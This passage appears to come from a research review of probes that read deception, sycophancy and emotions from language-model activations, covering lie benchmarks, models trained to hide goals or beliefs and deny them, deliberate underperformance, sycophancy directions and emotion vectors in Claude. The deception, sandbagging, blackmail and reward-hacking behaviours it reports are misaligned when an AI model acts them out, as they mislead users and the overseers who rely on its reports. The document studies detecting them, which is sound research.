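Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the facts for 2.5 percent. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and that different intentions need different probes. *Rift* (2026) suggests that one of its own probes may have learned to detect a fiction game rather than lying, because all the lies in its training data came from a prompt that began by proposing such a game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions.

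The benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers several kinds of lie, sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four parts of it to test probes trained on synthetic deceptive replies. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary logistic probe at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The last column is for a probe that was trained on half of the same dataset and reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it was being deceptive.

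| The lie | One fifth of the way up | Two thirds of the way up | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity because the prompt says to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to know it and keep it secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

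The probe did best on the instructed lie. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, it was wrong so consistently that reversing its outputs would have made a good detector. In the original benchmark paper, a similar probe in Llama 3.3 70B had the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.12.

Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. A simpler explanation is that the probe may track something like bad conduct. In most of its training examples, the liar behaves badly. Here the model lies to refuse help with something dangerous, while the honest answer admits to hazardous knowledge. Under either explanation, a researcher who had tested the probe only on false identities would have called it a deception probe and mistaken these lies for honest answers and the honest answers for lies.

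Some of the labels are poor. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the benchmark's examples of Llama 3.3 70B answering hazardous questions wrongly, and the checking model disagreed with the marked answer in 34 percent of the supposed lies. But random labelling errors would pull a score towards 0.5, so they can't explain a score of 0.13.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

Labelling lies and deception is harder than correcting wrong answer keys, because whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, and whether it is deception also depends on what the model is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence on both counts.

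Some false statements may be reflexes. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does this automatically, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponents to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users with a particular name may be more like the opossum. If reflexes and bluffs have little in common inside a model, a probe that fails to detect one could still detect the other.

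A model may also treat the situation as fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the secret service agent, it described itself snapping to attention before it reassured the President. When the researchers asked who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been saying false things as an actor does on stage, without trying to deceive anyone.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise under ordinary questioning. When they used prompts from MASK instead, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity once it was told to stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen, in which case its answers weren't lies. Probes do very well at detecting lies about identity, but some of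 the answers counted as lies could be sincere too.

Smith and colleagues trace the problem to how we attribute beliefs in general. If we know what an animal wants, we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure what it wants and what it believes. In an ordinary chat it also only talks, so no separate action could reveal a false statement.

One way to reduce the problem is to look only for statements the model believes to be false, without trying to establish whether it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this could help, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes. Another is to label lies using the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes states that it is going to lie. These labels are fairly trustworthy for current models, but they miss any lie the model doesn't state in its reasoning.

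### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this challenge by training 13 models to act on a hidden belief or goal and deny it when asked. One of these models believes that the user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form "allée". When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does and should deny it, then denies it. In situations that the training hadn't covered, one version of this kind of model behaved as if it held the belief in 60 percent of cases, and the other did in 78 percent. This is better evidence of belief than there was for earlier models trained to lie, but it is far from conclusive.

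Apollo's method did badly on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which means the probe still scored a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four. But a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated the two. An emotion probe could easily have the same problem, where differences between readings are meaningful but no fixed level is.

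Cooney and colleagues tested whether the secrecy training caused the failure by putting the same secret in the system prompt of a model without that training. Apollo's probe was still at chance, so the difficulty lay in the kind of lie. The team had also built another probe, which uses the model's activity at the "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it just lied. This probe scored 0.85 when the secret was in the prompt, but a median of only 0.65 across all the models trained to lie, so the training seems to have been the problem for this probe.

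Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same models. They assembled 163,016 transcripts. In half of them, the assistant contradicts information already in the conversation, for example by giving a wrong answer and then insisting that it answered accurately. A careful reader could spot nearly all of these falsehoods without knowing anything about the model. They trained several kinds of probe on the transcripts, including a small neural network that processes many layers and tokens at once. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could spot.

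In the clearest test, two models deny having the same hidden goal. One of them has the goal and the other doesn't. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, but the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. One worry is that it might have recognised the two models and not the lie. But the probes were also good at separating lies from honest denials within a single model:

| What the model hides | AUROC |
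|---|---|
| Five of the eight hidden goals | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| It believes the user is a man | 0.83 |
| It believes the user is a woman | 0.81 |
| It does badly at maths on purpose | 0.63 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues think that when someone asks the last model whether it underperforms, it may not believe that it does. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which supports this. But it's risky to infer what a model believes from the probe under test, because we could then attribute any failure of the probe to the model's beliefs.

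They also pressed models to change their answers to exam questions. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. In all but the smaller models, the best probes detected almost perfectly whether the model had abandoned its own view. Of all these tests, this one gives the most convincing evidence of what a model believes, because the model's answers without the hint provide an independent record.

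For the models with hidden goals, however, the researchers kept only lies that another model could recognise from the written reasoning. These may be easier to detect than lies a model never spells out. The researchers also asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908. The probe may therefore detect something close to a model's inclination to confess, rather than a separate internal record of lying.

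### Lies and the persona that tells them

When the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, one model in *Telling FIBS* steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 percent of the denials to enterprise customers, with 2 percent false alarms, but only 2 percent of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal.

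If that's right, the probe measures the belief of whichever persona is active, much as a story vector tracks whoever is speaking. The persona that answers a free user would then be honest in its denial, even though the same network would promote Bird Labs to someone else. The imagined router that switches to Bob is a similar case.

Mahadik and Skapars also used their deceptive and honest characters to make trained probes generalise better. The characters, eight deceptive and seven honest, had answered ten questions about disclosing awkward facts, such as what to include in a project handover when past decisions reflect badly on you. From Llama 3.2 3B's average activity for each character, the researchers found the directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ along which the characters differed most. The deceptive and honest characters lay at opposite ends of $u_1$, with the default assistant near the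 honest end. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activity $z$, but theirs used only three:

$$\left(z\cdot u_1,\; z\cdot u_2,\; z\cdot u_3\right).$$

Each probe was trained on one of five deception datasets and tested on the others. For most pairs of datasets, the three-number probe did better than the ordinary one, and the gains were largest where the ordinary probe had transferred worst. It lost some accuracy on pairs where the ordinary probe already transferred well, and sometimes on the dataset it was trained on. The results were broadly similar in Llama 3 8B.

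This adds to the evidence that different lies share a persona-like state, though Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the structure they found reflects real persona states or the way they built the directions. At least three of the five datasets consist of instructed lies or lies told in character. The gains are therefore mostly evidence of transfer from one kind of scripted lie to another, and much weaker evidence about lies that a model tells unprompted.

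### How far this carries over to emotion probes

A probe can pass demanding tests on one kind of text and still give reversed readings on another, as the lie detectors did. Something similar could happen to story vectors, even though they have done well on stories, ordinary documents and questions about drug doses. The story vector for anger already misses Claude's calm replies to insults.

The results also suggest that varied training text matters. Natarajan and colleagues' probes depended heavily on the wording of a pair of instructions, and Sofroniew and colleagues wrote all their stories with a single prompt. The *Telling FIBS* probes were trained on 28 families of text, and adding more examples kept improving the results. A "desperate" vector built from stories, dialogues, emails and work logs might well be more reliable than one built from stories alone.

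A probe seems able to catch a model's own lies even if the model only read the text used to train the probe. Almost none of the transcripts used to train the *Telling FIBS* probes came from the tested models, yet the probes still caught lies those models told. This weakens one objection to story vectors, that they come from recordings of Claude reading. But in those transcripts, the assistant told the lies in a chat. A story about a man at a pawn shop is further from Claude's own situation, and even Apollo's probes, whose training text was also in the assistant's turn, missed many of the lies.

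In other ways, emotions may be easier to detect than lies. A lie is a mismatch between what a speaker says and believes, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. The reasons for lying also vary widely, from obeying an instruction to keeping someone from building a weapon, and these lies may have little in common beyond being lies. Fear of an overdose and fear of an eviction are plausibly more alike. The evidence that the emotion vectors affect behaviour outside the stories is also stronger, since steering with "desperate" changed how often Claude cheated on coding tasks that never mentioned emotion.

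The greatest difference is in how researchers find out that a probe has failed. They could tell that the deception probe was wrong about hazardous knowledge because they had asked the model the same questions in a neutral setting. We can't ask Claude a neutral question that would settle whether it was desperate at 501,000 tokens, partly because post-training has shaped how it describes its feelings. Desperation also involves badly wanting something, and we are even less certain what a language model wants than what it believes. If the "desperate" vector read low when Claude was desperate during some part of its work, the transcripts would look calm, with no sign that the probe had failed.

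## Sycophancy, and vectors taken from the Assistant's own answers

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5. As with lies, researchers can check for it by comparing the model's answer with its answer to a neutral question. They also tend to build sycophancy vectors from the Assistant's own answers instead of stories about other people, so sycophancy is a good case for studying how much a vector's source matters.

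### How a persona vector is made

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and two of them, Runjin Chen and Jack Lindsey, later worked on the emotion study. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their procedure closely:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts for a trait. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to show the opposite.
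2. Have the chat model answer 20 questions under each prompt.
3. Have another model score every answer from 0 to 100, both for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard answers that score below 50 on either.
4. Average the residual stream over the words of the remaining answers, separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector, which is a difference of means like the truth direction.

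Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) report in *Playing Devil's Advocate* that Chen and colleagues could use such vectors to monitor sycophancy and to change how much of it a model showed. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used the same method to build a sycophancy vector, among others, to tell people what their own system prompts might bring out in a chatbot. Lu and colleagues applied the method to 240 traits.

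### What the instruction leaves behind

Persona vectors fix an obvious weakness of story vectors, since the sycophantic character is now the Assistant and the model writes the words itself. But the Assistant flatters the user because a system prompt told it to. Suppose the activity on flattering answers is a background $b$, plus a direction $d$ for sycophancy, plus a trace $i^+$ of the instruction to flatter. On the other answers it is $b$ plus a trace $i^-$ of the instruction not to. The persona vector is then

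$$v = d + (i^+ - i^-) .$$

Anything the two instructions share cancels out, but the difference between being told to flatter and being told to be honest remains. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove that difference, just as collecting more stories wouldn't separate desperation from a lack of options.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* suggests that this matters in practice. The study tested probes for sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance after removing text that gives the behaviour away, such as system prompts, and AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. For deliberate underperformance, AUROC was 0.89 with all the text in place but 0.51, about chance, on models trained to underperform without ever mentioning it. Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarises a related comparison of probes trained on natural, incentivised,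 prompted and off-policy answers. Probes for behaviour that is evident in the text generalised well to new settings, while probes for deception and sycophancy often did not.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used replies that the tested model wrote without being told whether to give in to the user. In each conversation, the assistant either corrects a user's false claim or stays neutral when the user states a strong opinion. The user then pushes back with one of ten stock phrases, and the tested model replies. GPT-5-mini wrote everything up to the pushback. Another model labeled the replies sycophantic or non-sycophantic, and its labels matched a human's in 88 percent of a sample.

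| | Story vector | Persona vector | Vector from pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shows the trait | A fictional character | The Assistant | The Assistant |
| Who writes the text | A model, before the recording | The tested model | The tested model, in the final reply |
| Why the trait appears | The researcher chose it | A system prompt asks for it | The user applies pressure |

Probes trained on these replies separated the two classes with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also worked, though in Llama the factual vector changed the rate of sycophancy by only 22 percentage points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector. A weakness remains because Baez and colleagues recorded the activity at the token that ends the reply, when the model had already processed the whole reply. The probe may therefore partly detect sycophancy in the preceding text, as a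 reader would.

For emotions, the equivalent of the last column would be a "desperate" vector built from Claude's own work on tasks that go badly, without anyone telling Claude to sound desperate, but the labels would be much harder to get.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Even a vector from the Assistant's own answers may combine several things under one name. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three of them:

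- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a user's false claim, although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally.
- **Genuine agreement:** the model repeats a user's claim, and the claim is true.
- **Sycophantic praise:** the model flatters the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the claim is true.

They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present, and computed a difference of means for each behaviour. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. At that stage the model represents little more than agreement. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07, and the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly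 orthogonal to both throughout, with cosine similarities below 0.2. The pattern was similar in four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

Steering along one direction mostly left the other behaviours alone. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
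| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

When Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for one behaviour from the model's activity, they could no longer detect that behaviour but could still detect the others. The exception was in early layers, where the two kinds of agreement overlap. The behaviours were also separable in a harder test with several turns of implicit pressure, though the effects were small.

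This is strong evidence against a single sycophancy direction, but weaker evidence that the model represents deference to the user as such. In this design, sycophantic agreement is always false and genuine agreement is always true, so a truth direction could partly separate the two. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) continues their work on praise and measures how often current models praise users excessively. On moral reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9 percent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7 percent.

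Baez and colleagues found that some models represent giving in on facts separately from giving in on opinions, but others don't. In Gemma, the steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on one kind still worked on the other, with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.91. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and the AUROC fell to 0.70 for the opinion probe on facts and 0.61 for the factual probe on opinions. The same method and label therefore gave roughly one direction in Gemma and two in Llama, so what holds for "desperate" in Claude may not hold in another model.

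*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a vector combines several behaviours. Buchan told Llama 3 8B that he held a view, asked whether it agreed, and then did the same with the opposite view. The model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the reverse, so its agreement reflected a preference for books rather than sycophancy. On tea and coffee, however, it agreed with whichever the user preferred.

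Buchan then steered the model with the average activity before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Agreement fell by 89 percent on the sycophantic items, but also by 14 percent on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in different parts of its activity space, yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Someone who had tested only false claims and matters of taste would have missed the drop on established facts and called the direction a sycophancy vector.

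Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why such mixed vectors still work. Even if a label covers several things, a difference of means overlaps with every linear representation that correlates with the label, so steering with it shifts them all at once. The same is true of story vectors. The "loving" stories may include a parent's tenderness, romantic devotion and kindness to a stranger, and steering with their average could affect Claude through any of these.

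A direction that a probe can read may not work for steering. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes to read sycophancy at different places in a model. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the residual stream carried the information, but steering worked only through a small set of attention heads in the middle layers.

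### "Loving" in over-supportive replies

Sofroniew and colleagues used the vectors they had built from stories to study sycophancy. In their test, users make claims that are very unlikely to be true, and Claude should push back without being harsh. Claude was seldom badly sycophantic, but the reading on the "loving" vector was consistently high on the most supportive parts of its replies. For example, one user said their late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. The reading was high when Claude answered, "I think you're finding comfort in a pattern that feels meaningful to you", and fell when Claude began to explain how good brains are at finding patterns.

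Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, even though "calm" prevented blackmail and reward hacking. Subtracting any of these vectors made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one example, a user believes their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely asks how many of the paintings did not come true. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it suggests the user "might be painting with extraordinary intuition" and should paint healing and hope. With "loving" subtracted, it makes much the same points as the unsteered reply, but bluntly.

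The "loving" reading could reflect the tone of the sentence, a response to the user, or a state of the Assistant that leads it to give in. Tone fits the readings best, because in the reply about the grandfather the reading dropped from one sentence to the next while the user and the subject stayed the same. A story vector can't show whether the Assistant also has a lasting warmth towards the user.

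There is also some evidence of a response to users, but it isn't specific to sycophancy. "Loving" was active just before Claude's reply on all twelve prompts that imply an emotion, including one from a user with a burglar at the door. This activity seems to accompany Claude's habit of answering people kindly, so a monitor that flagged every reply with high "loving" would flag many honest, kind ones.

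A comparison between Claude's base model and the finished model supports the same point. A user says that they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens, and asks it not to object. The base model's reply describes being honoured by the user's trust before it expresses concern, while the finished model's reply expresses concern straight away. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both, but "elated" and "jealous" fell in the finished model while "weary" and "gloomy" rose. Claude became more candid without its "loving" reading falling, so that reading can't distinguish a sycophantic reply from an honest one.

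The steering results are the best reason to think that the "loving" direction represents more than tone. The steered reply to the painter accepts different claims as true, and a condition that changes what the Assistant endorses is a state in the sense that matters here. But the steering was twice as strong as the steering that produced most of the blackmail, and it may also have made the user's story seem more touching and therefore more believable. Most plausibly, the direction represents the warmth with which the Assistant addresses a user, and enough extra warmth makes the Assistant concede factual points. How much this contributes to sycophancy in unsteered replies is unknown.

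It is also unclear which kind of sycophancy the "loving" vector increases. Claude's sentence about the grandfather comforts the user without agreeing that he controls the lights, while the steered reply to the painter comes close to accepting the painter's claim. Sofroniew and colleagues' score covers both kinds of reply. Steering Claude with the "loving" vector on Vennemeyer and colleagues' arithmetic problems would show whether it makes Claude agree that 18 − 12 is 5 or only makes Claude kinder when it gives the correct answer, 6.

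### Whether stories and answers give the same direction

No published experiment seems to have compared a vector built from stories with one built from the Assistant's own answers, for the same trait in the same model. Sofroniew and colleagues built their present-speaker probes from the Assistant's turns, but a model had scripted those turns in advance. Ferrara compared pain directions built from single sentences, and Kelkar and colleagues did not test their vectors against those of Chen and colleagues.

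The nearest substitute is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted persona vectors from base models, which don't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex instead. In the sycophantic version, Alex has an almost pathological need to please. The model then continued sentences such as one in which Alex is asked whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. The researchers filtered the continuations with a judge and took the difference of means as usual.

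The resulting vectors for sycophancy, rudeness and malice all changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, in its normal chat format. A direction found in text about a third person, before the model had any training as an assistant, can therefore make the Assistant more sycophantic. This is some of the most direct evidence that characters and the Assistant share machinery. However, the model was writing about Alex during the recording, while in the emotion work Claude was rereading finished stories.

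Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared different kinds of text, but only for an "evil" character and only in base models. They built one vector from descriptions of Alex, one from dialogues and one from stories, and tested each on all three kinds of text. The table shows how much each vector raised the evil score, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
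|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The story vector worked better on dialogues than the dialogue vector did. Yet the cosine similarity between any two of the three vectors was below 0.5, so less than a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along another. The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil; sadism, for example, became very rare with the dialogue vector.

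Even less similar vectors can produce similar effects. Kelkar and colleagues took vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from Lu and colleagues' collection and compared them with a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers to multiple-choice questions. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector (absolute cosine similarities below 0.17). Yet the vectors for the three most critical roles lowered the model's preference for the answer that matched the user's opinion, on average, by 68 percent as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B.

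In Qwen, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy, and the effect of the critical-role vectors was only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Some of their effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. The result is more convincing in Gemma, where random vectors had little effect.

Successful steering with a story vector is therefore poor evidence that the Assistant's own state lies along the same direction. This matters most when the story vector is used to measure that state. If a vector from Claude's own answers had a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the story vector, a one-unit rise along Claude's vector would raise the story reading by only 0.45, and an unrelated change in the text could easily hide that increase.

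## What evidence would establish the transfer

Researchers could compare a story vector with a vector built from Claude's own answers, but neither is a record of how desperate Claude was. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the usual solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). When there is no independent record to compare a test with, researchers work out what else should be true if the test measures what its name suggests, then check whether it is. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire should rise before an operation, fall afterwards and roughly match what nurses notice. A test that keeps passing such checks has construct validity.

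A failed check is harder to interpret. If the scores don't rise before the operation, the questionnaire may be bad, or operations may worry people less than we thought. With Claude, the theory is the weaker part, because nobody has much practice predicting what a language model's desperation would do.

### The five premises as tests

| Premise | Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
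| 1. The Assistant's state is the right target | Compare conversations in which the same model behaves differently | Differences in the Assistant's state account for the differences in conduct | Conduct differs while the Assistant's state stays the same |
| 2. Characters and the Assistant share the direction | Build a second probe from the Assistant's own unscripted episodes, and try each probe on the other's material | Each works nearly as well on the other's material as on its own | Each is near chance on the other's material |
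| 3. A reading on the Assistant's words belongs to the Assistant | Give the same setback to the Assistant and to another agent whose log it reads | The reading rises more when the setback is the Assistant's | The reading rises equally |
| 4. The activity shapes behaviour | Hold the reading at its usual level while Claude works | The behaviour becomes rarer | The behaviour is as common as before |
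| 5. The direction tracks the named state | Compare it with a vector built from calm people in the same straits | The "desperate" vector predicts and changes conduct better | The other vector does just as well |

If the second or third premise failed, we could not infer the Assistant's state from a high reading. If only the fourth failed, the vector might still make a good alarm. If only the fifth failed, the vector would need a new name, such as "short of options", but it could still help us predict and explain what Claude does.

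The first premise can only be tested after the others, because testing it requires a working measure of the Assistant's state. Experiments on models can't test whether people who ask about Claude's desperation have the Assistant in mind, which is part of the premise, because that depends on what those people mean.

### A matrix of emotions and methods

Two measures can agree with each other and still both measure the wrong thing. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Their method is to measure at least two traits in at least two ways and tabulate all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity). They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when the measures of different traits use the same method (discriminant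 validity).

Suppose researchers score 200 of Claude's coding sessions for desperation (D) and fear (F), each in three ways:

- "Story" is the story vector's average reading on Claude's words.
- "Own" is the reading of a probe built from other, unscripted sessions, in which Claude was either running out of ways to finish or about to do something it couldn't undo.
- "Acts" is conduct that the researchers defined in advance. For desperation, they count the shortcuts Claude takes to finish. For fear, they count how often it stops to check before an irreversible step.

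All the correlations in the next two tables are invented. Bold marks two measures of the same emotion. This pattern would support transfer:

| | Story D | Story F | Own D | Own F | Acts D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story F | 0.30 | | | | |
| Own D | **0.70** | 0.20 | | | |
| Own F | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.30 | | |
| Acts D | **0.50** | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.15 | |
| Acts F | 0.10 | **0.45** | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.20 |

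All six bold correlations are higher than any of the other nine. The story vector for desperation goes with the Assistant's own desperation and with shortcuts, and has little to do with fear. This pattern would not support transfer:

| | Story D | Story F | Own D | Own F | Acts D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story F | 0.80 | | | | |
| Own D | **0.35** | 0.35 | | | |
| Own F | 0.35 | **0.35** | 0.30 | | |
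| Acts D | **0.20** | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.15 | |
| Acts F | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.20 |

Here the story vector for desperation correlates at 0.35 with the Assistant's own desperation and at 0.20 with shortcuts. With 200 sessions, both correlations would be statistically significant, and researchers who had studied only desperation would probably report a success. But the story vector for fear correlates just as strongly with both, and the two story vectors give mostly similar readings. They would be measuring something broader, such as how badly the session is going. The probes built from Claude's own sessions distinguish the two emotions, so in this example the Assistant has distinct states that the story vectors miss.

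The numbers need two adjustments before anyone interprets them. Noise limits how high a correlation can go. If the reliability of the story reading is 0.8 (the correlation between two independent scorings of the same sessions) and that of the shortcut count is 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between them is

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63,$$

so the 0.50 in the first table would be a strong result. The 0.70 would be less impressive than it looks, because the two probes are barely different methods. Both take a dot product with the model's activity on the same words, and if Claude writes "This is getting desperate", both may respond to the wording. The correlations with conduct therefore deserve the most weight.

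Anthropic has already combined several measures in its welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It used the model's self-reports, behaviour and emotion readings, and concluded that the model appears to be "the most psychologically settled model" the company has trained. The measures agreed on one very broad trait, but an even tone learned in post-training could also produce that agreement. The result would be more convincing if they also agreed on which topics made the model sad and which made it angry.

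### Pain felt and pain seen

Neuroscientists have tested a similar transfer in people by studying whether the brain represents another person's pain in the same way as one's own. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes a long-standing consensus that the two are closely connected, based mainly on brain scans that showed activity in the same regions for both. Critics replied that the shared activity might reflect something more general, such as arousal, or that the same region might contain two separate representations.

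Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. They scanned 28 people while applying painful heat (46, 47 or 48°C) to a forearm or foot, and also while the people looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined having those injuries themselves. Participants rated the intensity after each trial. Krishnan and colleagues then tested two patterns of brain activity on both kinds of pain. Earlier work had developed one pattern to track felt pain, and they built the other to track the ratings of the pictures. The table shows how often each pattern correctly identified the more intense of two levels, where guessing would be right half the time.

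| Pattern | Heat | Pictures of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Seen pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither pattern performed reliably differently from chance on the other kind of pain, and the correlation between the two patterns across the brain was −0.03. Yet a conventional analysis of the same scans again showed strong activity for both kinds of pain in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Within those regions, the weights of the two patterns were negatively correlated. So a region can be active during both kinds of pain even when a measure of one is not a valid measure of the other. The equivalent failure for Claude would be a story vector that ranked characters' desperation perfectly but ranked Claude's own episodes at random.

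Other studies have had different results. For *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness* (2016), Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues scanned 19 women as they received painful shocks or disgusting tastes, or saw a friend receive them. The researchers matched the shocks and tastes for unpleasantness. In the left anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, a classifier trained on a woman's own pain could also detect her friend's. But it could detect the friend's disgust as well, and even unfair offers in a money game. The classifier seems to have detected general unpleasantness, much as in the second invented matrix. If the researchers had tested only pain, they could easily have concluded that pain itself was shared. In the right anterior insula, by contrast, the activity was mostly specific to the kind of experience and to who was having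 it.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, found evidence closer to real transfer. They built patterns from scans of 238 people looking at pictures of injuries and of faces in pain. These patterns predicted felt heat pain in a separate set of scans, but did not respond to upsetting pictures without pain. Tor Wager co-wrote both this study and Krishnan and colleagues', so the disagreement isn't simply one between rival laboratories. A difference in method may explain part of it, because Zhou and colleagues trained their patterns to tell painful pictures from harmless ones, while Krishnan and colleagues trained theirs on degrees of intensity, which is a stricter test.

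The closest parallel to story vectors is *A Common Anterior Insula Representation of Disgust Observation, Experience and Imagination* (Jabbi, Bastiaansen and Keysers, 2008). The same people tasted bitter liquids, watched actors look disgusted after tasting something, and read and imagined disgusting scenes. All three tasks activated part of the anterior insula, although its connections with other regions differed between tasks. This overlap is encouraging for anyone who builds probes from written scenes, but Krishnan and colleagues found that overlap can coexist with a complete failure of cross-prediction.

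This work suggests that researchers using emotion probes should test whether a story vector tracks the degree of the Assistant's state, not only its presence, and compare it with vectors for other unpleasant states. Transfer is more likely in a language model than in a person, because Claude learns of its own predicament and a character's in the same way, by reading text, whereas a person senses heat through the skin and a picture through the eyes. For the same reason, a shared direction in Claude is weaker evidence about whose predicament it represents.

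The neuroscientists also had an advantage. They could ask people how much it hurt, and they built their patterns to match the answers.

### Asking the model

Claude's statements about its feelings can't play the same part unless they depend on its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report has to be accurate. It has to depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The dependence has to be internal, so the model can't be inferring its state from its own earlier output. And the model has to represent that it is in the state, not just be more likely to produce a certain word.

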